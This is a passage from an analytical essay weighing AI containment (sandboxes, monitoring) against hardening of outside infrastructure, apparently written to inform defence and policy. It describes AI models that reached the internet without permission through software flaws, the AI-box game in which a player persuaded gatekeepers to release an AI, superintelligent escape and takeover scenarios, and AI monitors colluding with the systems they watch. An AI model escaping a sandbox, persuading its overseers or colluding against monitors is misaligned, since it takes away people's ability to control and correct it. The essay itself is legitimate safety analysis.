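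The estimates depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is plausibly because developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen. If so, the public tests make the buffer look shorter than it is.

A single large advance can also lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If closed models otherwise stay on that trend and open-weight models remain six or seven months behind it, open-weight models will match Mythos Preview in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after its April release. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its own results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat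 such a jump.

The gap may already be closing faster on one task. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos had turned 8 of 18 Firefox security patches into working attacks. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests may not be equally hard, but they suggest an attacker no longer needs a restricted model to attack Firefox users during that delay.

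Repairs can use up the entire half-year buffer even if defenders find the flaw on the first day. If a software maker takes its full 90 days to release a patch, and owners then take the three months that Moody's found typical to install it, the whole process takes about six months. Owners cannot always hurry, because they often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, according to Axios. Many repairs take far longer. At their pace from May to November 2026, open-source maintainers would need nearly four years to patch all the flaws that Anthropic had already reported to them, though some of those reports are probably duplicates.

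The buffer is long enough for some targets but far too short for others. A browser maker may be able to find a flaw, fix it and update most users within weeks. But a utility that needed two years to replace its substation controllers would be exposed for 18 months after a six-month buffer ended. It should therefore start the replacement based on a forecast, before anyone has built the dangerous model, and use the buffer for work it can finish in that time, such as disconnecting equipment that doesn't need a network and practising how to run the grid by hand.

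Developers should similarly vary their containment over time, placing the strictest limits on models whose abilities nobody else can yet obtain. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, strict limits on the older closed model protect the outside world much less, and the developer can relax some of them to make the model more useful. The developer should still keep that model away from company secrets, because an AI with access to the company's network could help steal the weights of a newer model.

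### Could one defence weaken the other?

Developers may take less care over containment if they believe the world can withstand an attack, and utilities may put off repairs if they believe developers have contained their AI. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that extra backup can make a system less reliable because two people assigned a job that either could do alone may each leave it to the other. Suppose that one guard working alone misses 5% of intruders. If two guards rely on each other and each misses 25%, together they will miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, even if their mistakes are independent.

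Some relaxation of containment would be reasonable, because containment prevents less harm when the outside world is harder to damage. But people may relax it too much, or relax it because of hardening that exists only on paper. In the simple model with u at zero, hardening that halves h cuts the risk from 0.04 to 0.02. If developers then let c double, the risk returns to 0.04, and if they let it triple, the risk rises to 0.06.

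With u at 0.5, the objection is weaker against hardening and stronger against containment. Hardening that halves h would reduce the risk from 0.22 to 0.20 even if the developer then abandoned containment. Halving c lowers the risk only to 0.21, and owners could cancel that gain by letting h rise from 0.40 to 0.42. When dangerous AI can come from several places, neglecting hardening because one company has good containment is the worse mistake.

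Most owners are unlikely to make that mistake deliberately. Few hospitals consider the quality of OpenAI's sandbox when they set their security budgets, and the threat from criminals is reason enough to install patches. A developer deciding whether to release a model is more likely to take owners' defences into account, and it also acts first. Varian shows that when reliability depends on the sum of both parties' efforts, the first to act can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to the second. In that case, acting in turn never produces a more reliable system than acting at the same time.

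Governments and companies can reduce this problem by testing each defence as if the other had already failed. A developer would have to show that its sandbox holds, and could not count hospitals' security patches in its favour. A hospital would have to show that it could keep treating patients if a capable AI were loose. Varian's negligence rule has a similar advantage, because a developer could not excuse a careless test by saying that the victim should have had better security.

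### Riding out the arrival of advanced AI

Governments also have to decide how much to rely on resilience to protect them from one another's AI. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race between states that expect the first to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when some strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can ride out a nuclear first strike can still retaliate, so its rival has less reason to strike and the country itself has less reason to panic.

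The AGI Rideout strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to the fast-changing military capabilities that AI could give an adversary. Frelinger and Mueller hope that this would deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. They do not offer it as a way to win or slow the AI race. They want the United States to put avoiding a strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

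This differs sharply from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for rivalry between states. Under that strategy, a state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so a data centre that nobody could break into would undermine it. The Rideout strategy does not depend on that vulnerability. It fits better with containment, since a developer can protect its weights without weakening anyone's deterrent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also suggests an alternative to threats of preventive war, combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

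A strategy that relies on resilience is attractive because a country can begin without a treaty and much of the work will be useful even if AGI takes decades. But it mainly deals with hostile states, and it does nothing to limit how many actors eventually obtain dangerous AI. Protecting American AI companies and countering enemy weapons would not necessarily do much for a small hospital, so if resilience is to cover ordinary targets too, someone still has to pay to protect the weakest ones.

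Hardening would also have to happen early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a "robot insurgency". The participants stressed that a successful response would depend on what the government had built beforehand. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan, all of which take longer to prepare than a crisis is likely to allow.

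## Could either hold against an AI far more capable than people?

The attackers in Poland were human, and the AI models that broke into Hugging Face failed at most of what they tried, so neither case is much of a guide to a superintelligence. Many people who study AI risk have long assumed that no barrier would contain one, because its strategies would be too varied and sophisticated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that "sooner or later, it will out," a line Carlsmith quotes.

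Bostrom's claim is about containment, but the same reasoning applies to hardening, since an AI that could escape any box could probably also break into any power grid. A box that eventually fails could still be worth building if it gave the outside world enough time to prepare, such as five years rather than an afternoon.

### The AI-box game

Some people thought a superintelligence would be safe if it could only exchange text with its makers, who could always refuse to release it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the AI would persuade them to release it, and in 2002 he set up a game to test this. He played the AI in a private chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper didn't release him. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players agreed to keep everything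 except the result secret, so nobody else knows how he did it.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were only two games, and the rules he wrote down afterwards favour the AI in some ways. One gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and cannot consult friends. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think gets an immediate reply, as if the week had passed. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI.

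Other rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI player may not offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing words that release the AI does not count. The player is also human, and a superintelligence might be much more persuasive.

Both sides have won later games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's loss. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A reader of that account suggested that gatekeepers answer every argument with "That might very well be so" and then refuse.

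The games are decent evidence that a person determined to keep the box closed can sometimes be talked into opening it. They don't show how often this would work, or whether it would work on a committee, a variant Yudkowsky suggested. They may also test the wrong weakness. The models that reached the internet without permission in the summer of 2026 did so through software flaws and badly configured tests, and none of them had to persuade a gatekeeper.

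### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues seem to go further in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final journal version 2021), where they argue mathematically that containment is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

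Suppose an algorithm could take any program and input and correctly determine whether running them would harm people. Now take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

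Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. A checker for it would have to handle every possible program and input, which is impossible.

The proof about the harm checker is valid, but the paper gives "containable" an unusual meaning. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Locking a computer in a room without a network connection is a different kind of containment. It requires no prediction of what the AI will do, and it blocks many harmless actions along with the harmful ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that is allowed to answer "not sure". Its owner can refuse to run any program the checker hasn't cleared, though this will block some harmless programs too.

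The theorem also leaves open whether people can contain a particular system. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result does not rule out an algorithm that answers the halting question for some inputs. "Busy beavers", an example that Alfonseca and colleagues used, illustrate this. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states was the best possible, because nobody had managed to analyse about 40 others. No general procedure can decide such questions for programs of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case. Its computer-checked proof showed that the old record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the best possible.

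Alfonseca and colleagues expected an objection of this kind. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted enough. This is a fair point about verifying the AI, but it is less persuasive about verifying the sandbox, because the program that enforces a sandbox can stay small and simple however complicated the AI inside is.

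They also concede that people run billions of programs every day without a guarantee and are safe for all practical purposes, but they doubt that this extends to superintelligence. Their argument shows only that nobody can use one AI to guarantee that the risk from any other AI is zero, which few advocates of either defence promise.

### Plans that people cannot recognise

Carlsmith gives a less formal reason for pessimism that is harder to answer, which is that an AI could use superhuman strategies that people could neither foresee nor recognise. He thinks this problem affects both the AI's local environment and the broader world. A developer would have to close routes out of its sandbox that no engineer has imagined, and a utility would have to do the same for routes into its control room.

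A defender as skilled as the attacker may still lose. Suppose a museum hires one master thief to protect a painting from another. The hired thief may see hundreds of ways to steal it, most of which look innocent until the painting is gone, and be unable to block them all.

If people could recognise every dangerous plan in progress, guards with enough time and attention might still cope. People may be able to do that with an AI roughly as capable as they are, although it would probably be much better than them at some things.

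Carlsmith expects both containment and hardening to need trusted superhuman help against a full superintelligence. A helper is "trusted" in his sense if people can assume it is not secretly working against them. Human workers usually qualify, as do AI systems too weak to scheme, but another copy of the superintelligence does not, because it might side with the first. Carlsmith calls relying on such copies "an extremely dicey game", since people would have to detect superhuman cooperation between them.

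Hardening has a modest advantage here because it makes collusion between AIs less likely. A developer's monitoring AI works right next to the system it monitors, and the two may be nearly identical. An AI that repairs software at a laboratory in Indonesia would find it much harder to conspire with a superintelligence in an American data centre. But if both came from the same training, they might still behave alike without communicating.

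The problem also limits how much anyone can learn from tests. Human professionals failed to take control of DARPA's helicopter, but that is no evidence that a far more capable attacker would fail. Carlsmith suggests using red teams that include AI systems and testing dangerous routes in pieces. If an escape would take five steps, the red team can attempt each step separately, so that no success leads to a real escape. But even a red team as capable as the AI might overlook a route that the AI would find.

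### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Some people go further and conclude that only a superintelligent agent could stop another. People would then need superintelligent guards, but the guards and the AI they were guarding could overpower everyone else if they worked together. Safety would therefore depend on the guards' motives, and containment and hardening were supposed to avoid relying on an AI's motives.

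Carlsmith takes the claim seriously but doubts it is true in general. The superhuman help could come from many weaker AIs that check one another's work, or from narrow systems that are not agents. Some of it could come from ordinary tools whose properties people can verify, such as a short program that checks proofs. Even if a defence required several superintelligent agents, they might lack a private channel for planning a revolt.

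Carlsmith also allows for an exception where defence is so much easier than attack that a weak defender can hold off a much stronger attacker. Encryption is the obvious candidate. An ordinary phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and as far as anybody knows, all the world's computers together could not decrypt it without the key.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND base their case for optimism on such exceptions. They argue that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, information theory and computation, and hypothesise that engineers can design reliable safeguards that use those limits.

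In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At first, AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, so Alice and Bob take their keys offline. As AIvan becomes more capable, they shield their equipment so that it doesn't leak radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they assume that AIvan can even invent new physics, and fall back on a one-time pad.

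A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. Alice shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by a random amount, and Bob, who has the same list of amounts, shifts it back. Suppose AIvan intercepts seven scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into ADVANCE, another turns them into RETREAT, and every other seven-letter string also has a key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely, so the scrambled letters contain no clue about which message Alice sent. Even with unlimited computing power, AIvan would learn only the message's length. This holds as long as the key is truly random, Alice and Bob never reuse it, and AIvan never sees it.

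AIvan could still try to deceive or persuade Alice and Bob themselves. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose dividing the secret among several people. Suppose the secret is a single digit, 7. Its owner picks two random digits, say 4 and 9, and gives them to the first two people. The third person gets 4, which makes the total end in 7 (4 + 9 + 4 = 17). The first two know that their digits add up to 13, but the third digit could be anything, so the secret could be too. No amount of intelligence can work out the secret from only two people's digits. A longer password can be split digit by digit in the same way.

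AIvan now has to win over all three people. The number of people needed to stop it depends on how persuasive it is. Bringing its chance of success down to one in a million takes six people if it has a 10% chance of persuading each one, 20 people at 50%, and 132 at 90%. Nobody can measure these percentages for a superintelligence that does not exist yet, and the arithmetic assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be. But each person who refuses may raise the alarm, which is a large part of why Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion is an uncertain way to attack.

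Requiring all five shares is also inconvenient for the owners. If five people each have a 5% chance of being ill or losing their share, all five will be available only 77% of the time. A method known since 1979 splits a secret so that any three of five people can recover it, and enough people will then be available 99.9% of the time. But if AIvan has a 10% chance of getting each person's share, its chance of getting enough shares rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 117.

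### Existing safeguards, speed and new science

Critics of the RAND paper like the goal of protecting targets from any AI, whoever runs it, but they think the paper relies too much on safeguards that human attackers have already beaten. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, could travel on USB sticks, so keeping a computer off every network did not stop it. A manipulated employee can carry a message out of a shielded room or hand over an encryption key. A limit on data leaving a building may not help if a few words are enough to do harm.

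These cases show that people apply the limits badly, but they don't refute the limits themselves. Somebody carried the USB sticks across the gap. A facility that let nothing in or out would have been safe from Stuxnet, but hard to run. The critics are still right that a defence has to work with real employees, who might, for example, read a message protected by a one-time pad aloud to the wrong person.

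The critics also worry about speed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want repeated, careful security evaluations, which could take years, and AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in much less time. Putting several people in charge of each dangerous control would also be an enormous job, because the world contains thousands of nuclear weapons, along with water supplies, food factories and cars that receive software over the internet. Governments would have to take the risk seriously enough to start early.

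The hardest objection to answer is that a superintelligence might develop a weapon from new science that makes the defended computers irrelevant. A medieval castle fortified very well against knights would not have helped against an atomic bomb. Known physics puts some limits on any such weapon, since it would need energy and materials, and somebody or something would have to build it. But people cannot protect every target against a weapon whose form they do not know.

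Vermeer was much less hopeful in a November 2025 RAND paper about what to do once a rogue AI has spread around the world. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable. Shutting down parts of the internet would severely disrupt society and probably still miss some copies. Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one is speculative and might create a second AI that nobody controls. The two papers are compatible, because safeguards built in advance around a particular secret or machine can rely on the limits of physics and information in a way that a search of the whole internet cannot.

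### A limit that fell in October 2026

Computation is the least secure of the limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater name, because most of what experts believe about it is unproved. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, but researchers have known faster methods since the 1980s (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, the fastest known method in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps. For 100 variables, that reduces roughly 10^30 steps to about 400 billion, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

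The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some fixed number c above zero, every possible method of solving the problem needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers have used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

In October 2026, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate one the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for Anthropic's proof on 16 October without human input. For any c above zero, however small, 3-SAT with n variables can now be solved in fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

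"Large enough" can be very large. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Later algorithms may be more practical, but this one wouldn't help anyone break a code.

The safety of deployed encryption never depended on this hypothesis. AES, for example, is a standard that protects much of the world's data. An attacker can express the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but describing all the scrambling steps takes thousands of variables. With 10,000 variables, OpenAI's algorithm would start from 2^10,000 possible settings, while trying every key takes 2^128 attempts. For decades, attackers have also had methods against RSA, an older form of encryption, that take less than exponential time, and its users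 have responded with longer keys. Cook adds that 3-SAT may still take more than polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open. A practical polynomial method for 3-SAT would be a disaster for nearly all encryption in use.

The refutation should still make people less confident in such limits, because many experts had relied on the hypothesis and an AI that is not a superintelligence overturned it. Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, either.

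AI has also made some progress against actual codes. In July 2026, it found a faster way to recover keys from HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack still takes exponential time, but the attack roughly halves the bits of security. If a scheme should take 2^128 steps to break, such an attack would reduce that to 2^64, about 18 quintillion times less work.

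AES fared better that summer. PostQuantum (2026), a website about encryption and quantum computers, reported that Anthropic's Mythos found a better attack on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, but the full version has at least ten and kept a comfortable safety margin. The same site reported in October that nobody had described a practical attack on ML-KEM, a new standard meant to withstand quantum computers, despite a disputed claim about the mathematics behind it. Defenders can keep large safety margins like these and encrypt important data twice with unrelated methods, so that an attacker has to break both.

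One-time pads and divided secrets would be no weaker against a far more capable AI, because their security doesn't depend on how fast anyone can compute. Hardening can use the same idea. A grid operator could store a list of random 20-digit codes at a substation, with a different code for each command in each hour. An AI that has not seen the list has one chance in 10^20 of guessing a given code, however intelligent it is. It could still steal the list or deceive the person in the control room who is authorized to use it. The operator would also have to deliver a new list by hand periodically, which is feasible for a few hundred substations but not for everything on the internet.

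### Do both defences suit weaker AI best?

Carlsmith concludes that restricting an AI's options works best for earlier, weaker systems, and hopes that those systems will help people secure the next generation. He advises "a lot of skepticism" towards any plan that depends on robustly restricting a full superintelligence without trusted superhuman help. His own route could also fail at any generation. If it took five generations, and each had a 90% chance of safely helping with the next, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

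Containment fits his conclusion well. A developer chooses which model to run, so it can keep using one that its sandbox can hold and delay one that it can't. If the developer did have to hold a superintelligence, it would at least have only a few buildings to protect, and it could cut the cables and allow very little output. The remaining danger would come from how people used that output. A superintelligence that only supplied mathematical proofs for a simple program to check would be fairly safe. One that designed medicines would be much less safe, because people might not be able to find a harmful effect it had hidden.

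Hardening is probably a weaker defence than containment against a superintelligence itself, since it has to protect every serious target against methods nobody has thought of. But it would still help against weaker systems, which will remain in use after stronger ones arrive. Criminals would keep attacking hospitals with last year's open-weight model, and good software would stop some of them. A hospital might even withstand an attacker far more capable than any human if the AI defending it were nearly as capable as the attacker and the staff had reason to trust that AI.

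Hardening takes so long that most of the defenses a superintelligence would face will have been built earlier, with help from weaker AIs whose work people could still check. A utility that waits for a superintelligence's advice on protecting its substations may be unable to tell whether the advice is good.
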